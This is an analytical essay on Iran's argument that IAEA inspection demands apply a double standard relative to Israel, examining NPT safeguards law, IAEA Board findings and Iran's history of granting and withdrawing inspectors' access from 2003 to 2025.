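# Iran's double-standards argument against IAEA access demands

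## What may inspectors demand in Iran, and why not in Israel?

Iran's double-standards argument is that demands to inspect its nuclear sites are unfair because other states, above all Israel, do not face them. Iranian officials usually make it alongside an appeal to national sovereignty. The demands come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. The inspectors have far wider rights in Iran than in Israel because Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and agreed under it to put all its nuclear material under inspection. Israel, which most analysts believe has nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty.

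### Two classes of member, three kinds of inspection

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has about 190 members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons but agree to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls this exchange the treaty's "grand bargain" in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Only the non-nuclear-weapon members have to accept safeguards, the accounting, measurement and inspection by which the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material.

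Other states objected to this inequality before Iran did. During the 1967 negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed a treaty that would send inspectors only to states without the bomb, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The United States responded by offering to accept inspections at home. It signed an agreement in 1977, which took force in 1980, and the other four nuclear-weapon states have similar ones. Under these voluntary agreements, each government decides which facilities to offer for inspection and excludes its military plants. Coverage can be thin. An appendix by four researchers of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, in Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* (2026), gives the American stock of separated plutonium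 as 87.8 tonnes, of which about 3 tonnes are under IAEA safeguards.

Non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran's, published by the IAEA as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), took effect on 15 May 1974. It covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on Iranian territory or under Iranian control anywhere. In practice that means uranium, thorium and plutonium once they are past the mine and the ore mill. It also covers material Iran has not declared, so inspectors have to check that Iran's declarations are complete as well as correct. The agreement lasts as long as Iran stays in the NPT, and neither side can amend it alone.

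States outside the treaty can accept inspection of particular items. A 1969 agreement between Iran, the IAEA and the United States applied safeguards of this kind to an "inventory", a list of material, equipment and facilities. Iran's comprehensive agreement suspended that arrangement in 1974. Israel, an IAEA member, has only item-specific safeguards, which apply at the Soreq research reactor, a small American-supplied plant south of Tel Aviv. Inspectors there may verify the listed items but have no right to search for others.

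### What Iran has to open, step by step

Inspection in Iran starts with the information that its safeguards agreement requires it to give the agency. Iran had to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, and it must report each later change in its stocks within thirty days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. If it believes that more material may be missing than set limits allow, it must send a special report without delay. It must also supply the design of every facility, including its location, purpose, capacity, layout and the flow of material through it.

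It also binds Iran to routine inspections. During these, inspectors can compare records with reports, measure and sample material, and use seals and cameras, but they may go only to the records and to "strategic points" that Iran and the agency have agreed in advance. Iran may reject an individual inspector, in which case the agency proposes another. It may also keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and let the agency read them there. If Iran concludes that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, Article 76 requires both sides to promptly make arrangements that still allow the agency to do its job.

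Iran and the IAEA disagree about how early Iran must disclose a new plant. The rule is in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical supplement that sets out the working details of the safeguards agreement. The original version required a state to supply the design of a new facility about 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, by which time the building could be almost finished. Modified Code 3.1 requires the state to do so as soon as the government decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and has since stopped applying it. The IAEA's Board of Governors held in its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the modified code remains a legal obligation and that Iran cannot suspend it unilaterally. The wording of the safeguards agreement favours the Board, because Article 39 provides for changes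 to the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement" and has no provision for one party to withdraw alone.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors were due there the next day, when Israel's attacks began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran: IAEA calls for return of inspections* (2026). By then the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to a confidential report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

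If the agency considers Iran's information and explanations, together with the results of routine visits, inadequate for its task, it may seek a special inspection, which can reach places beyond the strategic points. Iran must then consult at once. Under Article 77, access to the extra places comes "in agreement with" the government, so inspectors cannot visit a suspect building without that agreement. A dispute over the need for access can go to the Board or to a three-member arbitral tribunal. Even while arbitration is pending, the Board can decide under Article 18 that a step by Iran is "essential and urgent" for verification and call on Iran to take it without delay. The Board used those words about Iran in five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, and again in 2025 and 2026. Iran has therefore agreed to a procedure that can end in a demand for access to an undeclared place,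 although it does not let inspectors enter by force.

The IAEA can demand more access from a state that has brought the Additional Protocol into force. Such a state must declare more, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and give inspectors access at short notice, even to places it has not declared. The IAEA drew up the model text in 1997, after a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, the second under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped on 23 February 2021. From that date it would refuse access "beyond the Safeguards Agreement", according to a joint statement with the agency carried in Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'* (2021). The protocol does not bind Iran, so the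 agency can request access that only the protocol provides for but cannot require it.

### The Board and the Security Council

The Board has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22. Members prefer consensus, but none has a veto, and a safeguards resolution needs only a majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. Iran sees a lack of consensus as a sign of politics. After one such vote, its mission complained that the Board had acted "nonconsensually", according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times.

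In June 2025 the Board made two separate findings about Iran. It found non-compliance, meaning a breach of safeguards obligations, under the IAEA's Statute. There is no agreed definition of how serious a failure must be to count, so the Board has a good deal of discretion. It also found, under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material or built a weapon. Article 19 requires only that doubt remains after Iran has had every reasonable opportunity to remove it. Iran cannot take an Article 19 finding to arbitration, because Article 22 excludes it.

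The non-compliance finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain man-made uranium particles found at places it had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, had concluded that Iran did not declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency linked all three locations to a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s.

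The Board made this finding in its resolution of 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started. An IAEA resolution of November 2025 refers back to it under that date, and so does the resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations Security Council resolutions* (2026). In that later resolution, the Board regretted that a year had passed without a remedy and demanded full information on Iran's declared stocks and plants, with access to check it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly places the finding in June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to open the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Because the finding came before the bombing, the original breach has nothing to do with those sites, which became a second dispute.

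Once the Board has found a state in non-compliance, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 it left open when it would report Iran, so doing so needed another resolution. The Board has few sanctions of its own beyond cutting off technical assistance and suspending a state's membership privileges. The Council can issue orders and sanctions that bind every UN member, and it has done so with Iran. Resolution 1737 of 2006 ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and resolution 1929 of 2010 ordered it to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including modified Code 3.1. The Council suspended these measures under the 2015 deal. They returned in 2025, though Iran, Russia and China reject their return as invalid. Even if they are right, the 1974 safeguards agreement still binds Iran. New Council measures are unlikely while Russia and China hold vetoes.

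### Israel's arsenal and Iran's uranium

None of these steps has a counterpart in Israel outside Soreq. The Israeli government neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. *Double standards?*, an Al Jazeera analysis by Siddiqui, reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told CNN in 2018 that "we won't be the first to introduce it" and that his interviewer would get no better answer. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Israel had about 90 warheads in January 2026: 50 for land-based Jericho missiles, 30 for aircraft and 10 for cruise missiles on submarines. They attach "a considerable degree of uncertainty" to these numbers, and Siddiqui reports expert estimates from 80 to 200.

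Much of the uncertainty comes from the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, where analysts believe Israel makes its plutonium. The appendix to the SIPRI chapter estimates the stock at about 870 kilograms, plus or minus 100. This assumes that the reactor has spent part of its time since 1997 making tritium, a form of hydrogen used to boost warheads. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as 1,150 kilograms. The appendix lists none of the plutonium as under safeguards. SIPRI also reports that Israel stepped up construction at a new site near Dimona in 2025, possibly for its weapons programme. An inspector at Soreq has no authority to ask about any of this. Israel has no safeguards agreement that covers Dimona, so keeping the site closed violates no agreement, and the Board cannot find Israel in non-compliance for it.

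Because its inspectors were in Iran to measure, the IAEA can estimate precisely that the country held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began on 13 June 2025. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to around 90 per cent in weapons-grade material. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By an IAEA yardstick of 25 kilograms per weapon, that was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can say how much survived the bombing, though the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the stock remain at one site. As Siddiqui points out, the figure Washington cites against Iran came from the IAEA, which has no comparable view of Israel's programme.

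### Timeline

- 2002: The IAEA begins to investigate allegations of secret nuclear work in Iran, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). An exile group had exposed the sites at Natanz and Arak that summer.
- 2006: The Board reports Iran to the Security Council for the first time. The Council orders Iran to stop enriching and then imposes sanctions.
- 2015: Iran and six powers conclude the nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran accepts a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment and much closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions.
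- 2018: President Trump withdraws the United States, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance. Iran keeps to the limits for another year before it starts to exceed them.
- 12 June 2025: The Board finds Iran in non-compliance.
- 13–24 June 2025: Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States strikes three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdraws its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of a report by Grossi in Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), published in Persian.
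- 28 February 2026: Israel and the United States open a second war on Iran, in which nuclear facilities come under attack again, as noted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: The Board reports Iran to the Security Council for the second time, twenty years after the first.
- 19 November 2026: The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting covered by Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Inspectors have visited the undamaged power station at Bushehr, but none has entered the sites bombed in June 2025 since the attacks.

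## What exactly does Iran argue?

Iran's complaint about double standards contains five arguments, which concern its sovereignty, the comparison with Israel, a promise about Israel that accompanied the NPT's extension in 1995, the IAEA's alleged partiality, and the danger that inspections help the countries bombing Iran. Officials often present them as one, but each rests on its own evidence, and someone who accepts one can reject the others.

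Much of this language is older than the war. In *Discursive Foundations of Iran's Nuclear Policy* (2007), the political scientist Homeira Moshirzadeh traces the policy to discourses of independence, justice and resistance that shaped the 1979 revolution and then the Islamic Republic. In this account, independence and justice gave meaning to Iran's persistence with the programme, and resistance explains why its policy had recently hardened. The appeal to sovereignty belongs with independence, and the complaints about Israel and the agency belong with justice. Farideh Farhi, writing in *Middle East Strategic Perspectives 1*, dates the foundations of a nationalist nuclear discourse to the presidency of the reformist Mohammad Khatami. A more moderate government in Tehran would therefore probably keep making these arguments.

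### Sovereignty

Iran argues that a state owes inspectors only the access it has agreed to give, and that inspectors who go further intrude on its military and political independence. In Iran's view, the IAEA and Western governments want more access than it agreed to, so it can refuse the excess without breaking its commitments. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, made this argument in November 2026 when he rejected unlimited inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

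The opening premise is ordinary treaty law. It works well against demands based on the Additional Protocol, which Iran never ratified, but badly against the agency's requests in 2026. A report by the IAEA (2026) describes a letter of 29 January in which the agency requested reports on damaged facilities that Iran had declared and on the nuclear material in them, along with the access needed to check those reports. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement covers these requests. To refuse them, Iran has to argue that something has happened since 1974 to change its obligations, and it cites the war.

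### The comparison with Israel

President Masoud Pezeshkian gave the comparison its best-known form at the UN General Assembly: "The atomic bomb is in Israel, but the inspectors are in Iran." An Iranian deputy foreign minister, quoted by Mehr News Agency, called the sentence an indictment of the whole international system. He contrasted Western support for Israel, which never joined the NPT, with the punishment of Iran, which never left it. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had made the same argument in 2018, before the war. In *Statement by Ali Akbar Salehi at the 62nd General Conference*, he contrasted Israel's refusal of inspections with Iran's verification system, which he called the most robust anywhere.

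Iran argues that Israel has nuclear weapons and accepts almost no inspection, while Iran has none and accepted a great deal. It holds that the more dangerous programme deserves at least as much scrutiny, and concludes that the present arrangement is unjust. Few people outside the Israeli government would dispute the claims about Israel. Pezeshkian's claim about Iran needed qualifying by November 2026, because inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites.

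The disputed premise in Pezeshkian's argument is that inspections should depend on how dangerous a state is, whereas under the NPT they depend on what the state has agreed to. His supporters can answer that consent is a poor basis for inspections if it leaves members worse off than states that stay out of the treaty. Abbas Akhoundi, a former Iranian minister, made a version of this argument in Tehran Times' *Nuclear hypocrisy and the erosion of international law*, written during the June 2025 war. He warned that smaller nations would learn that legal commitments do not protect them from great powers, and that the treaty might not survive. This concern about incentives is serious whether or not Iran has kept its own commitments.

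### The bargain of 1995

When the NPT's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, its members extended the treaty indefinitely and, at the same conference, adopted a resolution on the Middle East. Esmaeil Baghaei, spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry, explained what Iran takes this to mean in a post on X on 18 November 2026. L'Antidiplomatico's *L'Iran accusa l'AIEA di doppi standard sul nucleare rispetto a Israele* reproduces the post in English.

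Baghaei wrote that the members used the resolution to call on everyone in the region, "without exception", to join the treaty and accept comprehensive safeguards. The United States, Russia and Britain endorsed it. He described it as part of the package that made the indefinite extension possible, and added that the members named Israel's accession specifically in 2000. On this view, the non-nuclear states gave up a valuable chance in 1995 to let the treaty lapse or to bargain over its renewal. Israel is still outside the treaty thirty-one years later, and the argument is that the governments that wanted a permanent treaty, and got one, cannot now treat its absence as a neutral legal fact.

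The European Union, whose members France and Germany have pressed Iran hard for access, agrees that the resolution still matters. Its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Safeguards* (2025) describes the resolution as valid until its goals are achieved. Iran's argument is weaker when it calls the resolution a promise. The treaty's members called on Israel to join, but Israel was not one of them and promised nothing. If anyone broke a promise, it was the governments that backed the resolution and then did little about it. The IAEA did not make the bargain, and it cannot make a state join a treaty.

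### Partiality

Iran also compares itself with other NPT members. It argues that a fair inspectorate would hold every member to the same standard of proof, but that the IAEA holds Iran to a stricter one. Iran concludes that the agency's findings are political and give no basis for further demands.

Najafi made most of this case to the Board on 9 September 2026. In Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, he complains of "selective amnesia" about 2015, when the agency issued a final assessment of Iran's past work and the Board closed the file. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. Iran also sent the agency an explanatory note that month, circulated as INFCIRC/1416. In Mehr's Arabic text of the note, Iran accuses the agency of later changing its findings on questions that had been technically settled. Iran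 also blames Israel for some of the material against it, and told the IAEA's General Conference in 2023 that Israel had been fabricating information about Iran's programme for years.

The point about "one gram" does not answer the Board's finding of June 2025, which concerned undeclared material and activities. These breach the agreement even if nothing goes to a weapon. Najafi reasonably argues that the IAEA's Statute requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, but he then writes as if only verified diversion would count.

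He also did not name any other member that the Board had treated more leniently. Iran's treatment is unequal only if the agency has been more lenient with members that had similar problems. France, Germany, Britain and the United States praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), but their praise does not settle the question either, because they are parties to the dispute.

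Najafi conflates the inspectors who write the reports with the Board that votes on them. The governments on the Board have their own interests, and the United States, which was bombing Iran, sponsored the resolution the Board considered that day. Iran could be right that the Board acts politically even if the inspectors' measurements are sound.

### Danger

Iran's argument from danger has two versions, the first of which is about physical safety. The United States and Israel bombed inspected sites in 2025 and again in 2026, and further attacks are possible. Iran argues that neither inspectors nor Iranian staff can work there safely, and that normal inspections must therefore wait. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the same danger. Grossi accepted part of this argument in September 2025, when he told the Board that the attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspection work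 (IAEA, 2025). He and Iran disagree about how long that suspension can last.

The other version of the argument is that inspections could help the United States choose its next target. Inspectors record the location and condition of nuclear material, and the agency reports to the Board, where the United States has a seat. In an explanatory note of November 2026, Iran complains that it has no firm guarantee against this. It also points to a reward of 20 million dollars that the US government had offered for sensitive information. According to the Tehran newspaper Kayhan, Iran had already accused Grossi in its September note of publishing confidential details about the location and nature of its stocks. Tabnak reported Grossi's reply of 18 November, in which he said that the agency had no part in the reward scheme and did not give confidential information to any state, including the United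 States. His reply covers the inspectors' data but does not fully address Iran's worry, because a report to the Board can reveal a good deal even if the agency keeps the underlying data confidential.

Akhoundi goes further and accuses the agency of enabling the attack. Israel struck within a day of the Board's resolution and, he writes, cited it as part of its justification. Even if Israel did cite it, that would show only that Israel used the Board's finding, not that the Board voted in order to help Israel.

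Iran also puts the argument in legal terms. It points out that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. It cites the records of Committee 22, the IAEA committee that drafted the model for such agreements, to argue that a war can halt an agreement in practice even while the text stays in force. Najafi also cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, where Article 61 covers events that make a treaty impossible to perform and Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. He reads both as allowing a state to suspend an obligation.

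Iran's objection based on physical danger would end once the bombing stops and the sites are safe, but its objection based on the risk from information could last as long as a hostile government sits on the Board. Iran offers to help inspectors resume work once all threats have ended "fully and permanently", according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran raps IAEA over safeguards expectations amid aggression*. Nobody can certify that a threat has ended permanently, so this condition could postpone inspection indefinitely.

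### The exchange between Grossi and Baghaei

Baghaei was replying in his post to Grossi, who had spoken to reporters after addressing the Board on 18 November. Grossi said that there was no double standard because Israel was not a party to the NPT, and that there would be one if Israel were a party and he treated the two countries differently. He called the accusation misleading, or perhaps based on ignorance of what the treaty requires, according to Infobae's *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026). He added that he would still like Israel and every other country to join.

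Grossi's reply addresses only the comparison with Israel. He defines a double standard as treating two states differently when they have the same obligations. The comparison fails on that definition because Israel and Iran have different obligations. Iran could still support its charge of partiality under the same definition if it showed that he treated it more strictly than another NPT member in the same position. He was also speaking only about his own conduct, not that of the Board, which finds states in non-compliance.

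Baghaei answered that Grossi "confuses formal legal status with institutional responsibility and impartiality". Without denying the difference in legal status, he turned to the 1995 bargain and asked how a nuclear-armed state's exemption from comprehensive safeguards could fit the aims of the non-proliferation system. He argued that if membership makes Iran accountable, Israel's non-membership must not become a "permanent shield" against demands that it join.

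Grossi was defending how he applies the existing obligations, while Baghaei was attacking them for being unequal. Both men could be right, because an official can apply unequal rules consistently.

They do disagree about whether the IAEA has a duty to press Israel to join. Baghaei exaggerated when he accused the agency of "remaining silent" about the states outside the treaty. He quoted Grossi's denial but left out the wish that came with it, and the agency's members regularly discuss the matter, under a Board agenda item on safeguards in the Middle East and a General Conference item on Israel's nuclear capabilities. Israel (2025) told the General Conference that the latter item, brought by the Arab states, had "singled-out" Israel for many years, and it appealed to the equal rights of all IAEA members. Baghaei could fairly reply that years of discussion have not led to inspections at Dimona.

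He ended by contrasting Grossi's "I condemn" about violence at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian control, with the more general language Grossi used about the attacks on Iran. Israel's legal status doesn't answer this charge, which is about how Grossi speaks about attackers. But even if the charge is fair, it doesn't establish what access Iran owes.

### Inspect Israel too, inspect us less, or we may refuse

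Iranian officials use these arguments to support three different conclusions. The mildest is that Israel should be inspected too, a view Iran could hold while still admitting inspectors itself. This conclusion follows most naturally from the comparison and from the bargain of 1995, and Baghaei goes no further in his post. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi made a similar point in Press TV's *Disarmament without dealing with Israel’s nukes is meaningless* (2026), where he called global disarmament efforts futile if they ignore Israel's arsenal.

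A further conclusion is that the IAEA should inspect Iran less. Evidence that the agency is partial would support this conclusion, because Iran could reasonably ask it to drop demands that it does not make of comparable members. The comparison with Israel supports it much less. Inspecting Israel more would also remove the inequality, and that is what Baghaei asks for. He evidently thinks that comprehensive safeguards would make the region safer, which is a reason not to loosen them in Iran.

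The evidence about Israel does not establish the conclusion that matters most for access, which is that Iran may refuse it. If Israel joined the NPT tomorrow and opened Dimona to inspectors, the IAEA would still not know what had become of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and Iran would still owe it an account. If Israel had never built a bomb, but it and the United States had attacked Iran anyway, Iran's argument from danger would be exactly as strong as it is now. To get from Israel's arsenal to a right of refusal, Iran also needs the premise that it may withhold what it owes the agency until Israel accepts the same duty.

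| Argument | What it supports best | What Iran must still show to justify refusing access |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Inspect us less | The access goes beyond Iran's 1974 agreement |
| Comparison with Israel | Inspect Israel too | A non-member's freedom releases members from their duties |
| Bargain of 1995 | Inspect Israel too | The members made Iran's duties conditional on Israel's accession |
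| Partiality | Inspect us less | Bias cancels the duty, instead of entitling Iran to a fairer procedure |
| Danger | Refusal for a time | The danger covers every site and report withheld, and no safer arrangement would do |

Iran's diplomats seem to see the difference. When Najafi defended the lack of access on 9 September, he cited the war and the agency's conduct, and did not mention Israel's nuclear weapons, its absence from the NPT or the 1995 resolution. The list of statements kept by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) shows that Iran spoke on safeguards in the Middle East the next day, under a separate agenda item, and on Israel's nuclear capabilities at the General Conference a week later.

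Iran does not officially claim a right to refuse access. Najafi told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but was unable to perform them. In November, Iran repeated its "firm commitment" to resume them in full when conditions allow, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This position is hard to reconcile with Iran's 2025 law suspending inspectors' access, which the European Union raised in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025). It is also hard to reconcile with Najafi's own speech, in which he argued that international law lets a state suspend such obligations and then denied that Iran had done so.

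## How has Iran used the argument when asked for access?

Iran has repeatedly opened and closed sites to inspectors since 2003, while Israel has stayed outside the NPT. Iranian officials complained of unfair treatment at almost every stage, but they changed inspectors' access mostly after a vote by the IAEA's board, new sanctions, a deal or an attack.

### Military sites, 2003 to 2005

The early disputes concerned military sites, where Iran's appeal to sovereignty was strongest because safeguards apply to nuclear material and an ammunition factory normally has none. But in late 2003 Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily, partly to keep its case out of the Security Council.

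Inspectors wanted to see Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran with links to the military, but Iran razed it first. Iran said the defence ministry had to return the land to the city after a dispute. By September 2005, Iran had also not answered the agency's requests to interview people who had worked there, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005).

The agency got further at Parchin, a complex of hundreds of buildings south-east of Tehran where Iran's military industry develops and makes explosives. It wanted to know whether any of this work was for a nuclear weapon. On the first visit, in January 2005, Iran opened one of four areas, and five buildings within it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Should Grant the IAEA Further Access to Parchin* (2005). Inspectors moved freely in and around those buildings, took samples and saw no relevant equipment. This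 was a form of managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Iran then went months without agreeing to a second visit.

On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance but did not yet report it to the Security Council. It also urged Iran to open "certain military owned workshops". *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reproduces the passage, in which the Board acknowledged that such measures "extend beyond the formal requirements" of both the safeguards agreement and the protocol. Iran could therefore correctly say that the Board was asking for more than Iran was obliged to give. It made this point even when it cooperated. In written comments published by the IAEA, Iran objected that the interviews the agency requested went beyond both texts, then pointed out that the agency's head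 of safeguards had interviewed the man concerned anyway.

Iran let three inspectors back into Parchin on 1 November. Diplomats quoted in Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005) saw this as an attempt to avoid a referral to the Security Council. Iran's legal duties had not changed since the summer, but the risk of a referral had grown.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the first withdrawal

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made the fairness argument at the UN General Assembly on 17 September 2005. He accused powerful states of imposing "nuclear apartheid" by denying other NPT members the technology for peaceful nuclear energy. He was defending Iran's right to enrich uranium more than objecting to inspectors, and he offered foreign companies and governments a share in the enrichment programme. The speech did not begin a policy of refusing access, since Iran let inspectors back into Parchin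 six weeks later.

Iran withdrew access after the Board voted on 4 February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Ahmadinejad ended Iran's voluntary use of the Additional Protocol from the next day. In the same order, reproduced in *Ahmadinejad orders suspension of NPT Additional Protocol*, he promised to keep cooperating under the NPT and the safeguards agreement, as Iran was obliged to do.

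By April 2006, Iran had offered to provide a timetable within three weeks for settling the agency's remaining questions if its file stayed "in full" with the agency, according to the IAEA (2006). The UN Security Council kept the file and imposed its first sanctions in December. In January 2007, Iran barred 38 inspectors, reportedly from Western countries that had supported the sanctions.

In March 2007, days after a second round of sanctions, Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires early disclosure of new nuclear plants. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified rule, so it could go back to the original one. It used this argument again in September 2009, when it revealed the enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain at Fordow and said it had not been required to disclose it earlier. Iran returned to the modified code under the 2015 deal and stopped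 applying it again on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### Parchin again, 2012 to 2015

In November 2011 the IAEA reported having information that Iran had built a large steel chamber at Parchin for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. IAEA negotiators asked to see the building in January and February 2012, and Iran refused both times. It replied that inspectors had already visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing, and that a military site could not be opened to them every time a foreign intelligence service made a new allegation. Iran first wanted a written procedure that covered all the agency's questions and how to close them.

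Iran's reply had some merit, because an investigation with no agreed end can go on as long as other governments supply allegations. But the 2005 inspectors had not entered the building now in question. While the two sides negotiated, satellite pictures showed Iran demolishing structures around it, removing soil and laying asphalt. The agency warned that this would make any later inspection less useful.

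The dispute eased as the wider talks advanced. Iran and the agency agreed on a Framework for Cooperation on 11 November 2013. They agreed on a "roadmap" for settling questions about past work in July 2015, on the day the nuclear deal was concluded. The Security Council resolution welcoming the deal, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), mentions both documents.

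Under a separate arrangement for Parchin, Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them, and Yukiya Amano, then its director general, visited the building that September. Critics objected that Iran was collecting the evidence in its own case. The agency considered the procedure sound and reported in December that the samples did not support Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals. The Board closed the file anyway, and sanctions relief followed in January 2016. Iran had thus conceded a version of the access in 2015 that it refused in 2012. The inequality with Israel was the same in both years, but in 2015 Iran had an agreed end to the investigation and a large economic reward for accepting it.

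### Two undeclared places, a law and 27 cameras

USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* dates the next investigation to 2018, the year the United States left the deal. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two places that Iran had never declared. Iran refused, saying it had no duty to answer allegations about past activities and that the intelligence behind them was fabricated. Its case for sovereignty was stronger than before because the Board had closed the earlier file, but weaker because Iran was again applying the Additional Protocol, which covers undeclared places.

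The Board called on Iran to cooperate on 19 June 2020. On 26 August, while Grossi was visiting Tehran, Iran agreed to admit inspectors "voluntarily", and the agency said it had no further access requests at that stage. Inspectors visited both places by the end of September. The United States was then trying to restore UN sanctions against the wishes of most of the Security Council, and an open quarrel with the inspectors would have damaged Iran's position in the Council.

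After Iran opened the sites, samples from one of them, Varamin, contributed to the non-compliance finding of June 2025. An Iranian official could conclude that access only leads to more accusations, though the agency could hardly ignore what it found.

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist whom USIP describes as the father of Iran's nuclear programme. Within days parliament passed a law whose title included the aim of lifting sanctions. The law gave the other parties to the deal about two months to restore Iran's oil trade and banking links. If they did not, the government had to stop applying the protocol, which it did in February 2021. Iran kept some cameras running but withheld the recordings, promising to hand them over if sanctions ended and erase them otherwise.

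Iran imposed two later restrictions after criticism at the Board. In June 2022, as the Board censured it over the undeclared sites, Iran began removing 27 surveillance cameras installed under the 2015 deal. About 40 others, which the safeguards agreement required, stayed in place. In September 2023, days after Western governments criticised it at another Board meeting, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, who were reportedly French and German. Iran accused the European governments and the United States of using the Board for political ends.

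Iran's safeguards agreement gave it the right to bar the inspectors, and its previous restrictions had also mostly complied with the letter of the agreement. The Board complained in June 2024 that Iran had used this right in a manner that "directly and severely affects" verification. Iran was still making small concessions while withdrawing larger ones. A US statement from that meeting, which USIP also reproduces, notes that Iran had recently let the agency service some cameras and had diluted a small quantity of its 60 per cent uranium.

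### The law of July 2025 and the Cairo understanding

After the June 2025 war, Iran went beyond withdrawing voluntary measures. The law signed on 2 July barred inspectors' access, reporting and new cameras until Iran had guarantees for its sites and its rights, according to a Tehran-based analyst writing anonymously for the Stimson Center. The law left the decision about resuming cooperation to the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body. The analyst also writes that Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July, but the IAEA had already decided to withdraw them.

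President Pezeshkian then made the double-standards argument an explicit condition of access. On 10 July he told the president of the European Council that further cooperation depended on the agency "correcting its double standards", according to Reuters' *Iran urges UN nuclear watchdog to drop ‘double standards’*. He gave partial reporting as an example, and Iran was also accusing the agency of failing to condemn the attacks, so his condition was about how the agency treated Iran and its attackers. It did not require Israel to join the NPT or open Dimona.

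Iran did not hold to the condition. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station at the end of August, and on 9 September Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed an understanding in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The Board had not withdrawn its June finding, and the agency had not issued the condemnation Iran wanted. But Britain, France and Germany had started the process of restoring UN sanctions. They were offering to delay it if Iran let inspectors back in and met other requirements, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025).

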